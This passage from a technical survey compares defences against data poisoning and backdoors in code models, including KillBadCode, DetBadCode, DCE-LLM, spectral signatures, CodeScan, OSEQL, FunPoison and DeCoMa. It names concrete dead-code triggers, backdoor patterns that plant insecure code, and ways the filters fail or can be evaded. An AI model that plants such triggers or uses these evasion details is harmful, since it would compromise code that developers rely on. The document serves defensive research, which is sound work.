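If the altered name appears several times, a transformer may predict later uses from the first. CodeLlama was also trained on a huge amount of public code and has probably seen many short endings like `rb`. The trigger's total under CodeLlama is then less distinctive, and common tokens can overtake it through small falls in cross-entropy across thousands of files. The method makes this easier because it counts every fall but never subtracts a rise.

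Model size also affects running time. Removing a token changes only a few probabilities under a 4-gram model, while a transformer may have to recompute every prediction after the gap.

Sun and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with dead code as the trigger.

### KillBadCode and DePA

DePA uses a seven-billion-parameter model and still separates poisoned programs from clean ones better than ONION does. This is consistent with the 4-gram result because DePA and KillBadCode detect different things. DePA measures whether a line fits the rest of the program and its description, which requires a model that can use a long context. KillBadCode looks for short sequences that are missing from clean code but appear repeatedly in the suspect dataset. A model with a long context or broad training can assign those sequences a high probability, which makes them harder to detect.

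| | DePA | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | One line at a time | One token at a time |
| What it compares | Lines within a program | Tokens over the whole dataset |
| Scoring model | CodeLlama, seven billion parameters | 4-gram, trained on clean code |
| Separate clean sample | Not required | About 2,000 snippets |
| Judging a single file | Possible | Not possible without a token list from a larger dataset |
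| What a reviewer receives | Suspicious lines in each program | Ten tokens for the whole dataset |

KillBadCode's output is much easier to review than DePA's. A person can read ten tokens in a minute, look up some of the files that contain them, and strike out any plainly harmless tokens. DePA gives a reviewer a separate set of lines for every flagged program, but it could detect a trigger that appears in only one file.

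The published scores do not allow a direct comparison. The nearest match is the outside test of KillBadCode, which used Python code, a 5% poisoning rate and the same two broad kinds of dead code as the DePA experiments. KillBadCode's F1 scores in that test were between 0.35 and 0.45, while DePA averaged 0.28 at its default threshold and 0.45 at its best one. The outside test used functions from existing code rather than programming exercises, so the comparison is weak evidence that KillBadCode is better, but it suggests the gap is smaller than Sun and colleagues' own results imply.

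### Conditions that KillBadCode depends on

KillBadCode almost stops working when CodeBERT's tokeniser replaces CodeLlama's. Average recall on the defect data fell from 100% to 8.37%, while the false positive rate rose from 10.07% to 14.53%, so clean functions were more likely to be deleted than poisoned ones. Sun and colleagues explain that CodeBERT's tokeniser cuts code into larger pieces. If it keeps a name and its added ending together, the trigger becomes a different token in each file, and its scores no longer add up across the corpus. This explanation fits BadCode better than dead code, but recall was also below 9% for both dead-code attacks. Anyone using another tokeniser should first check that KillBadCode finds a known trigger planted in a copy of the data.

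The clean sample matters even more. Recall improved as the sample grew to 2,000 snippets, then levelled off. The sample can come from a different source than the suspect data. In one test on duplicate Java code, switching to a different dataset raised the false positive rate only from 2.50% to 3.81% and left recall at 100%. But when Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the clean sample, equivalent to ten snippets in 2,000, recall fell from 100% to 0.11%. Once the 4-gram model has been trained on a few copies of the trigger, it no longer assigns the trigger a low probability.

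Someone could read all 2,000 snippets, but the test with computer science students showed that people find name triggers hard to spot. Yuan and colleagues suggest splitting the sample into parts and training a separate model on each. If one part produces a noticeably different list of suspicious tokens, the screener can exclude that part. This would help if the poison is in only one part, but not if it is spread evenly across all of them.

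KillBadCode also isn't suited to detecting triggers in comments. This is a serious gap for raw source files, which often contain long comments and licence notices that a model trains on along with the code.

More natural triggers weakened the method only slightly in its developers' own tests. Two attacks designed with KillBadCode in mind reduced average recall to 96.48% and 94.93%. When the triggers were statements that a language model had proposed to fit the surrounding code, Yuan and colleagues report recall of 94.22% on the defect data, but with a false positive rate of 23.52%. Recall was only 18% to 29% in the outside test, so the developers' results do not establish a lower limit on the method's performance against a determined attacker.

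Very common tokens make poor triggers. Sun and colleagues tried `get`, which appears in 61.48% of the Python functions in their search dataset. The chosen snippets stayed near the middle of the search results, on average 52.14% of the way down, compared with 4.71% for `rb`. The model had seen `get` in so many unrelated functions that it did not learn the attacker's association.

File length could be a bigger problem in practice. All four datasets consist mainly of individual functions, while a pretraining corpus contains whole files. If 5% of clean functions contain at least one of the ten tokens, and functions in the same file are independent, 64% of clean files with 20 functions would contain at least one. Names tend to recur within a file, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Splitting files into functions before deleting anything might reduce the loss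 of clean code.

### What DetBadCode adds

The extended version of the method, DetBadCode, is designed to delete fewer clean examples. It starts with KillBadCode's ten candidate tokens, then applies two more checks.

The first compares how often a token appears under different labels. In a defect dataset, where label 0 means "sound" and label 1 means "defective", an attacker who labels every poisoned function as sound will make the trigger unusually common under label 0. DetBadCode measures this with a log ratio:

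$$\mathrm{NFR}(t) = \log\frac{P(t \mid 0)}{P(t \mid 1)}$$

For example, a token that makes up 50 of every million tokens in sound functions and 10 of every million in defective ones has a ratio of 5 and a score of 1.61. A token equally common in both kinds of function has a score of zero. DetBadCode also computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the overall difference between the two distributions. It then keeps a candidate only if its association with a label is at least three standard deviations from the norm. An implementation needs to add a small constant to the counts, because a trigger that never appears under one label would otherwise cause a division by zero.

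The second check uses the syntax tree to test whether the token can be removed from the program. Removing `rb` from `get_credential_rb` doesn't change the name's meaning much, and DetBadCode measures that change by comparing vector representations of the two names. The remaining code must also parse and compile. For dead code, the check can consider removing the entire statement. DetBadCode keeps a file if none of its suspicious tokens are removable. This protects code in which the token is an essential part of a name, but offers less protection to a harmless logging call, which a program can usually do without.

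Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode on the three attacks with the most varied triggers. Recall stayed at 100%, and running times rose by a quarter to just over half.

| Task | False positive rate, KillBadCode | False positive rate, DetBadCode | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 14.50% | 6.25% | 20 → 25 min |
| Finding duplicates | 13.32% | 6.37% | 21 → 27 min |
| Code search | 8.79% | 6.46% | 43 → 55 min |
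| Code repair | 2.63% | 1.97% | 5 → 8 min |

The first figure is the average of the individual results, where the paper prints 14.04%. The abstract again gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, and the main results table repeats KillBadCode's figures under DetBadCode's name, so neither the abstract's rate nor the table's figures measure the improved method.

The researchers switched off one check at a time and found that comparing labels accounts for most of the improvement. The figures are average false positive rates over the same three attacks.

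| Checks applied | Finding defects | Finding duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.50% | 13.32% |
| Syntax tree only | 13.09% | 12.53% |
| Labels only | 9.40% | 7.14% |
| Both | 6.25% | 6.37% |

The two checks worked especially well together on grammar-generated dead code in C. The label check reduced the false positive rate from 14.88% to 7.77%, and adding the syntax check brought it down to 2.04%.

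But a strong link to a label doesn't prove that someone planted a token. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for identifiers that could mislead models trained on clean data. Every such identifier they examined contained at least one token associated with the target label in the training data, by the same cut-off of three standard deviations. In code search, the innocent word `filename` was one of them. DetBadCode is partly protected from this mistake because a token must first reach KillBadCode's top ten, but a rare name that happens to be common under one label could still meet both criteria.

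The label check also needs labels to compare. DetBadCode halved the false positive rate on defect and duplicate detection, which have two clear labels, but reduced it less on code search and code repair, which do not. Raw source files have no labels, which leaves only the syntax check. In the ablation, that check alone removed 6% to 10% of the false positives.

A screener could split a fine-tuning set into groups to compare, for example tasks whose descriptions contain the word "file" and tasks whose descriptions do not. However, it is hard to choose the word without knowing the attacker's target. Testing thousands of words would produce many strong associations by chance, so a cut-off of three standard deviations would no longer be strict enough.

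## Checks that do not rely on perplexity

The dead code in these attacks never runs, and a screener can test for that directly instead of measuring how surprising the code looks. Static analysis tools and trained classifiers can do this before anyone trains a model on the suspect data. Other checks require the trained model, because they test its internal representations or the code it writes for signs of poisoning.

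### What Vulture and Pylint flag

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Tsai and colleagues tried two static analysis tools for Python, Vulture and Pylint, on the four types of trigger they had used to test DePA. They counted a success whenever a tool flagged the inserted code as dead or unreachable. Both tools scored 0.00 on all four types. Pylint flagged one trigger, which raises Python's general-purpose `Exception`, but only for using too generic an exception.

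These tools mostly find a different kind of dead code. Vulture lists functions, imports and variables that a program defines but never uses. It also finds code that follows a `return` statement, and a few conditions simple enough to evaluate directly. It misses the condition `random() > 68`, because detecting it would require knowing which numbers `random()` can return. It also misses the logging trigger. The trigger calls the logging module it imports, so the import counts as used, and Vulture doesn't detect that a loop over `range(0)` never runs.

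*DCE-LLM* describes a wider test with 62 patterns of unreachable code. Vulture, the Python editor PyCharm and Java's just-in-time compiler each recognised only one pattern, code after a `return`. The Java editor IntelliJ IDEA recognised the most patterns, 18.

The triggers used by Tsai and colleagues can be found without running the program, because the definition of `random()` shows that the triggers' conditions never hold. A test run could show only that the guarded code did not run that time. Tsai and colleagues conclude that finding such conditions requires information from running the program, which is too pessimistic for their own triggers.

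### Reasoning about possible values

An analyser can replace each value in a program with the range of values it could take, then carry these ranges through the calculations. If `x = 10 * random() + 5`, then `x` is at least 5, so a block guarded by `x < 5` can never run. The same reasoning, with a little arithmetic, shows that the guarded blocks in the published triggers can never run either.

| Trigger | What the analyser needs to know | Conclusion |
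|---|---|---|
| `while random() > 68` | The result is at least 0 and less than 1 | Never true |
| `if (rand() < 0)`, in C | The result is never negative | Never true |
| `if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28)` | A sine lies between −1 and 1 | Never true |
| `if (exp(0.94) >= 11)` | The exponential of 0.94 is about 2.56 | Never true |
| `for i in range(0)` | The range is empty | The loop body never runs |

An exponential can be any positive number, including 11 or more, so the analyser can't rely on its range as it can with the sine. It has to calculate the value, which it can do here because the argument is a constant. If the argument were a variable that could take any value, `exp(x) >= 11` would sometimes be true, and the block would not be dead.

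A checker for these triggers needs only a short table of common functions and their ranges. In Python it should also confirm that `random` refers to the standard function, because a program can give that name to something else.

Range analysis can handle only some of the patterns in *DCE-LLM*. One program asserts that `a > 0` and then tests whether `a < 0`. Ranges can handle this because `a` must be positive after the assertion. Another program sets `b` to `a` rounded down and then tests whether `a < b`. Both variables could be any number, so their ranges overlap and don't rule out `a < b`. The analyser would have to record that `b` is never greater than `a`, a relation between two variables. A third program sorts a list and tests whether the first item is greater than the last, so the analyser needs a rule describing what sorting does.

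More rules would cover more patterns, but no set of rules can cover them all, because whether an arbitrary piece of code can ever run is undecidable. No program can answer that question correctly in every case.

Even a pattern that looks obvious can be wrong. One of the 62 has branches for `a > b` and `a <= b`, followed by a final `else` that supposedly never runs. The `else` does run if `a` is the floating-point value "not a number", because both comparisons are then false.

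A range checker can also raise false alarms. Programmers disable blocks with conditions such as `if False`, and the checker would correctly report these blocks as dead. A screener can distinguish them from poison by counting how often each form of condition recurs in unrelated files, much as KillBadCode does with tokens.

Like any check for dead code, this one misses BadCode's altered names and insecure examples.

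### Training a classifier to recognise dead code

DCE-LLM replaces hand-written rules with two trained models. To build a training set, its developers took Python and Java programs from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions. They labeled unused code with Vulture and IntelliJ IDEA. Such tools rarely find unreachable code, so the developers inserted their own, using 32 of the 62 patterns for training and the other 30 for testing. The dataset contains 12,628 normal samples, 4,495 with unused code and 2,516 with unreachable code.

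The first model, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, classifies a whole snippet as normal, unused or unreachable. To locate the dead code, the system removes each line in turn and measures how far the probability of the "unused" or "unreachable" class falls:

$$a_i = \max\bigl(f(C) - f(C_{-i}),\, 0\bigr)$$

Here *f*(*C*) is the probability that the full snippet contains unreachable code, and *f*(*C*₋ᵢ) is the probability with line *i* masked. The system masks conditions because deleting them could create new dead code. If masking a condition lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.10, that line scores 0.85. The system keeps every line that scores at least half the highest score.

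This method uses the same leave-one-out procedure as DePA, but the score comes from a classifier trained on labelled dead code. A line matters only if removing it affects the classification, however rare or awkward the line is.

The second model, a fine-tuned Qwen2 with seven billion parameters, checks the suspicious lines it receives, explains why they are dead code and proposes a corrected program. The table compares the complete system with two general models not specially trained for this task.

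| Model | Recall, unreachable code | Precision, unreachable code | F1, unreachable code | F1, unused code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCE-LLM | 95.85% | 97.47% | 96.65% | 94.02% |
| Qwen-2.5-coder-32B | 80.50% | 74.90% | 77.60% | 19.97% |
| GPT-4o | 82.99% | 52.08% | 64.00% | 40.98% |

The system also correctly classified 99.69% of normal samples. It achieved an F1 score of 90.91% for unreachable code in Go, a language absent from its training set.

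A screener may not need the larger model. CodeBERT alone reached an F1 score of 96.60% for unreachable code, almost the same as the whole system. It does not produce explanations or corrections, but a screener who plans to discard flagged files does not need them.

These scores measure how well the checks find dead code inserted into contest programs, and a training corpus differs in several ways. CodeNet's developers report that over 45.3% of its Java code contains dead code. If a filter discarded every file with dead code, only about 2% of the discarded files would be poisoned at a 1% poisoning rate, even with perfect recall. Maintained projects probably contain less dead code because contest programs receive no code review, but the filter would still discard many clean files.

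Discarding only files with unreachable code should reduce the loss of training data. The size of the reduction is unclear because the tools that labelled the dataset miss most unreachable code, including any that programmers wrote themselves, so some samples labelled normal may contain it. The classifier could have learned the style of the randomly generated blocks as well as the logic of their conditions. Recognizing the style might help it detect a crude trigger, but would help less with one that resembles the surrounding code.

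CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens, and many source files are longer. A screener would have to split these files into functions, which can separate a condition from the line that makes it impossible. The system also sometimes missed dead lines when several appeared together, and it performed worst on Python conditions that depend on a variable's type.

### Spectral signatures

Other checks use a model trained on the suspect data. If the model has learned a backdoor, its internal representations of poisoned examples may resemble each other, because it has to detect the trigger in all of them. A filter can look for that similarity even if the trigger is unknown.

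The spectral signature method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run each example through the model and record its representation, a long list of numbers *h*ᵢ.
3. Subtract the average representation, *h̄*, from each one.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the direction, *v*, in which the representations vary most.
5. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

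$$s_i = \bigl((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\bigr)^2$$

6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

The method depends on poison causing more variation than anything else in the data. Suppose that the poisoned examples make up a share *ε* of the dataset and that their representations lie a distance *D* from the clean ones, but are otherwise spread out in the same way. The poison then adds this much variance in the direction that separates the two groups:

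$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$$

In an invented example, clean representations have a variance of 1 in the direction where the poison adds variance, and a variance of 4 in another direction, perhaps one that reflects function length. The poison must add more than 3 to the variance for the method to choose the right direction.

| Poisoning rate | Distance the poison needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 |
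| 5% | 7.9 |
| 1% | 17.4 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the poisoned examples must be three times as far from the clean ones as at 10% for the filter to detect them, with distance measured in standard deviations of the clean representations. If they are closer, the filter picks the direction associated with length and removes unusually long or short functions instead.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering starts from the same internal representations. It divides the examples with each label into two groups using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If one group is smaller than a set threshold, the filter treats it as poisoned. This assumes that the most obvious way to split the examples in two is by whether they contain the backdoor.

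Sun and colleagues ran both methods in their comparison with KillBadCode, using CodeBERT and a 1% poisoning rate. The table shows average results across their five attacks. The code repair figures are averages of the individual results.

| Task | Spectral signatures, recall | Spectral signatures, false positives | Activation clustering, recall | Activation clustering, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
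| Finding defects | 26.11% | 13.15% | 27.24% | 26.17% |
| Finding duplicates | 1.04% | 3.09% | 22.80% | 34.05% |
| Code search | 7.42% | 8.89% | 16.79% | 26.75% |
| Code repair | 1.11% | 3.16% | 55.04% | 31.11% |

In most of these tests, the methods did about as well as random selection would have. Activation clustering flagged similar shares of clean and poisoned examples in defect detection, and a larger share of clean examples than poisoned ones in duplicate detection and code search.

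On code repair, activation clustering's results varied widely by trigger, so the average that makes this task look like an exception is misleading. The method found 99.84% of the examples with grammar-generated dead code and 98.61% of those with a single BadCode token, but only 29.98% of those with fixed dead code, slightly less than the share of clean examples it flagged. If it were recognising triggers, one would expect the opposite, because a fixed snippet should be easier to group than a varied one.

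The algorithm put about 31% of clean examples in the suspicious group. Because 1% of the dataset was poisoned, only about 3% of the flagged examples would have been poisoned, even where recall was 99.84%. The algorithm probably split the data by some ordinary property, and in two of the five attacks the poisoned examples happened to fall on the suspicious side.

Spectral signatures did better on two attacks in the defect data. They found 44.57% of the examples with grammar-generated dead code while flagging 8.49% of clean functions, and 48.03% of the examples with renamed variables while flagging 4.58% of clean ones. So some attacks do leave a trace in the model's internal representations, but a screener who doesn't know the attack cannot tell in advance whether the method will find it.

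### Why an early success did not carry over

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi were much more positive about spectral signatures. They adapted the method to source code in the same work that introduced the dead-code triggers, and concluded that the backdoors left a detectable trace in their models. Several differences from the later tests could explain the gap:

- **The poisoning rate.** Their attacks used rates of up to 10%, while Sun and colleagues poisoned 1%. In the invented example above, this alone makes the poison much harder to find.
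- **The model.** They trained models specifically to predict method names. CodeBERT begins with representations learned from a large body of other code, and fine-tuning may change these only slightly. Ordinary differences between functions could then outweigh the trigger.
- **The target.** With a static target, all the poisoned methods had the same unusual name. A poisoned function in the defect data merely has the label "sound", which it shares with thousands of clean functions, so the model has less reason to set it apart.
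- **The settings.** Someone has to choose which layer to read, how many directions to use and how many examples to remove. A team that adapts a method to its own data is likely to choose better settings than one that runs it as a baseline.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. But the later result agrees with two earlier studies of attacks on code search, cited by Sun and colleagues, that found both methods ineffective. Those tests are closer to the real task of screening a dataset whose poisoning rate is unknown and probably low.

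Both methods are also slow, because someone must first train a model on the poisoned data.

| Task | Training the model | Total time, spectral signatures | Total time, activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 33 min | 36 min | 37 min |
| Finding duplicates | 4 h 24 min | 4 h 27 min | 4 h 31 min |
| Code search | 6 h 53 min | 7 h 42 min | 7 h 44 min |
| Code repair | 24 h 20 min | 24 h 46 min | 24 h 48 min |

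Training accounted for most of the time in every task. A developer who already plans to fine-tune a model might accept this, but would have to train it again after removing the suspicious examples. A second full pretraining run would be prohibitively expensive. A screener could train a small model instead, but it might not learn the same backdoor.

CodeDetector also starts by training a model on the suspect data, then looks for individual tokens that damage the model's performance. Sun and colleagues show why this fails on dead-code triggers. When they added the sine trigger to clean test examples for duplicate detection, the backdoored model's F1 score fell to almost nothing. When they added the trigger's tokens one at a time, the most harmful, `sin`, lowered the score by only 0.01, far below CodeDetector's threshold of 0.3. The model had learned to respond to the whole line, so testing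 the line's tokens separately revealed very little. CodeDetector's code is not public, so Sun and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description.

### Scanning a finished model for vulnerabilities

A company that buys or downloads a code model usually can't inspect its training data. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) introduce CodeScan, a scanner that only needs to send prompts to the model and read its output.

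CodeScan relies on a side effect of poisoning. Once a poisoned model has generated the first token of the attacker's code, it tends to generate the rest, even when the trigger is absent. Because that first token is unknown, CodeScan tries many.

Suppose a developer is writing a web application with Flask, a Python framework. A clean model suggests `render_template()`, which protects the page against scripts hidden in user input. A poisoned model instead opens the template file and passes it to `jinja2.Template().render()`, which bypasses that protection. To look for this backdoor, CodeScan takes these steps:

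1. The user chooses a type of vulnerability and supplies about 20 ordinary prompts that should lead to secure code.
2. CodeScan adds one candidate token, such as `with`, to the end of every prompt and collects the model's completions.
3. It parses each line of the completions into a syntax tree and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in a file name then count as the same.
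4. It groups matching lines and continues only if one or two structures dominate.
5. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judges whether the recurring code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it tries the next token.

In step 4, a structure dominates if it appears in more than five completions and at least twice as often as the next most common. If 20 completions divide into groups of 12, 5 and 3, the largest group's structure dominates. If no structure dominates, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, which is highest when all groups are equal. If the entropy exceeds 85% of the maximum, the scanner stops and moves on to another token. Groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4, for example, reach 99%.

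Yan and colleagues tested 117 models. Of these, 111 were versions of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 with about seven billion parameters. Of those 111, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The other six were larger poisoned models, with up to 34 billion parameters. The attacks covered three vulnerabilities, and poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

The CodeScan paper compares its scanner with BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models that looks for completions with nearly identical tokens. The paper also tests giving every set of completions directly to GPT-5 mini, without first looking for a common structure. The table shows results for the smaller models.

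| Vulnerability | F1, CodeScan | F1, GPT-5 mini alone | F1, BAIT | Average time, CodeScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts hidden in web pages | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 28 min |
| Disabled certificate checks | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 90 min |
| Server open to all networks | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 56 min |

BAIT also flagged 19 of the 27 clean models, because ordinary code is repetitive. After the token `month`, for instance, a clean model may write the same list of months for every prompt.

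Only GPT-5 mini came close to CodeScan, and it had some help. When a scan reached its six-hour limit, the researchers gave the two comparison methods, but not CodeScan, the correct first token, which a real defender would not know.

Looking for a common structure first also made the scan cheaper. For backdoors that all the methods found, CodeScan spent an average of less than two cents per model on GPT-5 mini, while using GPT-5 mini alone cost up to $2.68. These figures exclude the cost of running the suspect model. The scan also stops as soon as it finds a vulnerability, so a clean model can take the full six hours for each type of vulnerability.

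CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but the published precision implies that it recovered the wrong code for three of them. It also flagged two of the 27 clean models, a false positive rate of 7.4%, though with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Yan and colleagues attribute CodeScan's errors mainly to GPT-5 mini, which sometimes mistook incomplete or harmless code for a vulnerability. They had chosen GPT-5 mini after a test on 300 vulnerable samples, where it recognised at least 98% when told what to look for. The test included no safe code, so it could not measure false alarms.

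In a separate test, CodeScan was tried at poisoning rates from about 0.2% to 5%. It recovered the attacker's code even at rates too low for the attack to work reliably, and no tested rate produced an attack that worked well but escaped the scan. In a model poisoned with three versions of a vulnerability, CodeScan missed one. The missed version was ineffective, appearing as the model's first suggestion for only one of 20 prompts.

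CodeScan's main limitation is that the user must name the vulnerability in advance. It would not detect a model that writes wrong function names or needlessly slow code, or one with a security flaw the user did not think to check for. It also cannot show that an attacker was responsible, because a model can learn insecure patterns from ordinary public code.

CodeScan also doesn't identify the poisoned training files, but it returns the code it found. A developer with access to the training data could search the data for similar code and review the files that contain it.

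### Checking inputs while a model is in use

The last chance to catch a trigger is when it reaches the model. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) describe their early check of this kind, OSEQL, in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*. OSEQL removes one line of the input at a time and records how the model's answer changes. If removing a line reverses the answer and changes the model's confidence far more than removing other lines does, OSEQL flags that line for a person to inspect.

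In one example, a C function does not check whether its memory allocation succeeded. A backdoored CodeBERT correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but classified it as safe after the line `int capacity = 5333;` was added.

Hussain and colleagues tested OSEQL on five models that find defects in C code and four that find duplicate Java code. It detected nearly all the inputs that had activated a backdoor and identified the line containing the trigger in about 98% of them. But it also flagged about 55% of clean inputs in the defect task and 75% in the duplicate task. Its average F1 scores, 0.78 and 0.72, were that high only because about half of the test inputs contained triggers. If 1% of inputs did, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

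In C, 39% of the false alarms occurred because the suspicious line contained only a curly brace, and removing it broke the syntax. Ignoring these lines raised the average F1 score in that task from 0.74 to 0.82.

OSEQL took about 3.5 seconds per input for defect detection and 6 seconds for duplicate detection. It works only with classifiers, so checking the input to a code generator would require a new way to measure changes in the output. The tests used only single-line triggers, such as unused variables and assertions that are always true. C compilers can warn about unused variables, so a screener could use less compute by looking for those warnings before training begins to find triggers like `int capacity = 5333;`.

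## Poison that a dead-code filter was not built for

Most of the checks described so far look for code that never runs or that seems out of place in its file. FunPoison, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in April 2026, adds redundant code that does run. It has no trigger or particular target behaviour, and is meant to make a model trained on the code worse at programming in general.

FunPoison is intended as a defense for programmers who are happy for others to run their code but don't want AI companies to train on it. The owner of a dataset can publish a poisoned copy that still works as software and give a clean copy to anyone with permission to train on it. A company that trains without permission should then gain nothing from the data. But the same method would work for someone who wanted to sabotage a model, so a screener has to consider it too.

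### Effect on code generation

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small code model, on 100,000 Java functions from a public collection. They then tested it on the Java part of HumanEval-X, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests, and measured Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt.

The model scored 0.31 (about 51 problems solved) before fine-tuning and 0.38 (about 62) after fine-tuning on clean data. When 10% of the functions were poisoned, it scored 0.20 (about 33).

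The researchers repeated the test with two larger models and with a second benchmark, MBPP. All the poisoned sets in the table had a 10% poisoning rate.

| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval-X | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval-X | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
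| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, HumanEval-X | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The damage was greatest in the smallest model. In CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, poisoning cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning but left the model no worse than before, which would still satisfy a dataset owner who wants to deter unauthorised training. In another small model, StarCoderBase-1B, a poisoning rate of 1% was enough to cancel most or all of the benefit.

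Running the poisoned code would not expose the poison. The researchers poisoned 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its unit tests.

Code that is harmless in one program can still harm a model trained on it, because the model learns to put similar statements into the programs it writes. Nobody has checked that those statements are safe there. In Java, for example, a single reference to a nonexistent class stops the whole program from compiling.

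The model's output is consistent with this explanation. At a 10% poisoning rate, the model wrote one kind of inserted statement 435 times, and 415 of these (95%) were in programs that failed their tests. About 80% of all its programs failed. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that the statements caused the failures. A model might also write familiar filler when it cannot solve a problem.

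A second count in the same table is hard to reconcile with the reported 20% pass rate. It lists 785 cases of copied fragments among 820 programs, 755 of them in failed programs. If each program was counted only once, at least 755 programs failed, so at most 65 (8%) could have passed. The researchers may have counted some programs more than once.

### The same fragments in branches that never run

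To test their explanation, Xiao and colleagues put fragments from the same pool behind conditions that are always false, which made the fragments dead code. The table shows how DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B performed after training on them.

| Training data | Poisoning rate | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.31 |
| Clean | 0% | 0.38 |
| Fragments that run | 10% | 0.20 |
| Fragments in dead branches | 1% | 0.37 |
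| Fragments in dead branches | 10% | 0.38 |
| Fragments in dead branches | 50% | 0.34 |
| Fragments in dead branches | 100% | 0.35 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the dead code had no measurable effect. The slightly lower scores at 50% and 100% may be due to chance, since the standard error of a score near 0.38 on 164 problems is about four percentage points. The gap between 0.38 and 0.20 is much too large to attribute to chance.

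In this experiment, a model fine-tuned on a great deal of dead code still programmed at least as well as it had before fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that dead code generally makes models worse at programming, which would be a reason to remove it whoever had written it. A team that only wants to protect general performance therefore has little reason to accept a dead-code filter's false positives.

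Xiao and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from placing the fragments on "executed paths". But training never runs the code, so the model's only clue that a fragment is dead is the false condition in front of it. The model may learn to write such fragments only after a condition of that kind, which it would rarely need when solving a problem. Or it may copy the whole dead branch, where the fragment never runs and so cannot affect the program's output. Counting how often the models trained on dead branches reproduced the fragments would help distinguish these explanations.

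The experiment does not test a backdoor, because the dead fragments varied and were not paired with any target behaviour, and the benchmark problems did not contain a trigger. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, note that a model with a dead-code trigger behaves normally on other inputs, so a successful backdoor would also leave Pass@1 almost unchanged. One would expect a score of 0.38 on ordinary problems from either harmless dead code or a well-hidden backdoor. Testing for a backdoor would require putting the trigger in the prompt and looking for the attacker's chosen output.

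### How DeCoMa looks for hidden pairs

FunPoison was tested against KillBadCode, which adds up token scores over a whole dataset, and against a newer filter, *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). DeCoMa is designed to remove watermarks, which are patterns that a dataset's owner plants to prove later that someone trained a model on it. A watermark works much like a backdoor, with a trigger and a target that the owner puts in the same examples.

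DeCoMa does not use perplexity. It works as follows:

1. Parse each example and replace specific names, numbers, strings and nested expressions with placeholders, so that different versions of the same construction match. Separately, split names into words, so that `isEmpty` becomes "is" and "Empty".
2. Count how many examples contain each pair of elements that could be a trigger and its target.
3. Ignore pairs found in fewer than 0.04% of examples. Flag a pair if its count is more than three standard deviations above the mean, both among pairs with the same trigger and among pairs with the same target.
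4. Discard any flagged pair that is also unusually common in about 2,000 clean examples, such as "numpy" and "np" in Python.
5. Delete every example that contains one of the remaining pairs.

Suppose an expression appears with many possible targets, in an average of 60 examples per target, with a standard deviation of 15. If it appears with one target in 400 examples, that pair is (400 − 60) / 15 = 22.7 standard deviations above the mean. DeCoMa then makes the same comparison for the target, across the expressions it appears with.

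DeCoMa found every watermarked example in its main tests, and every example poisoned with BadCode's name tokens when such examples made up 6.2% of the data. It processed 450,000 examples in about 17 minutes because it does not need to train a model. Recall was lower for rare patterns. When one pair of watermarks appeared in about 0.1% of the data, DeCoMa found 62% of the marked examples.

DeCoMa's main drawback is that it deletes about 37% of clean examples on average. It flagged between 32% and 43% of examples even in datasets with no watermark, so a large number of flagged examples is not evidence of tampering. The DeCoMa paper calls this rate low because models trained on the remaining data performed almost as well. Losing that much data may be acceptable with hundreds of thousands of similar functions, but less so with a small fine-tuning set.

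The paper also predicts that a method could evade DeCoMa if it did not depend on frequent pairs of triggers and targets. FunPoison has no such pairs.

### What the filters removed

At a 10% poisoning rate, KillBadCode detected 41% of the functions poisoned with FunPoison, and DeCoMa detected 54%. After filtering, 7.9% of the data KillBadCode kept was still poisoned, compared with 8.2% for DeCoMa. DeCoMa removed more of the poison but kept a dataset with a higher share of poisoned functions, so it must also have deleted more clean code.

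These figures imply that KillBadCode deletes about 24% of the clean functions and DeCoMa about 43%. Of 100,000 functions, 10,000 are poisoned. KillBadCode removes 4,100 of them and leaves 5,900. If those 5,900 make up 7.9% of the remaining data, that data contains about 74,700 functions, of which 68,800 are clean. KillBadCode therefore deletes about 21,200 of the 90,000 clean functions. The same calculation for DeCoMa gives about 38,500.

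In general, if a dataset has a poisoning rate *r*, the filter has recall *R*, and a share *q* of the remaining data is poisoned, the false positive rate is

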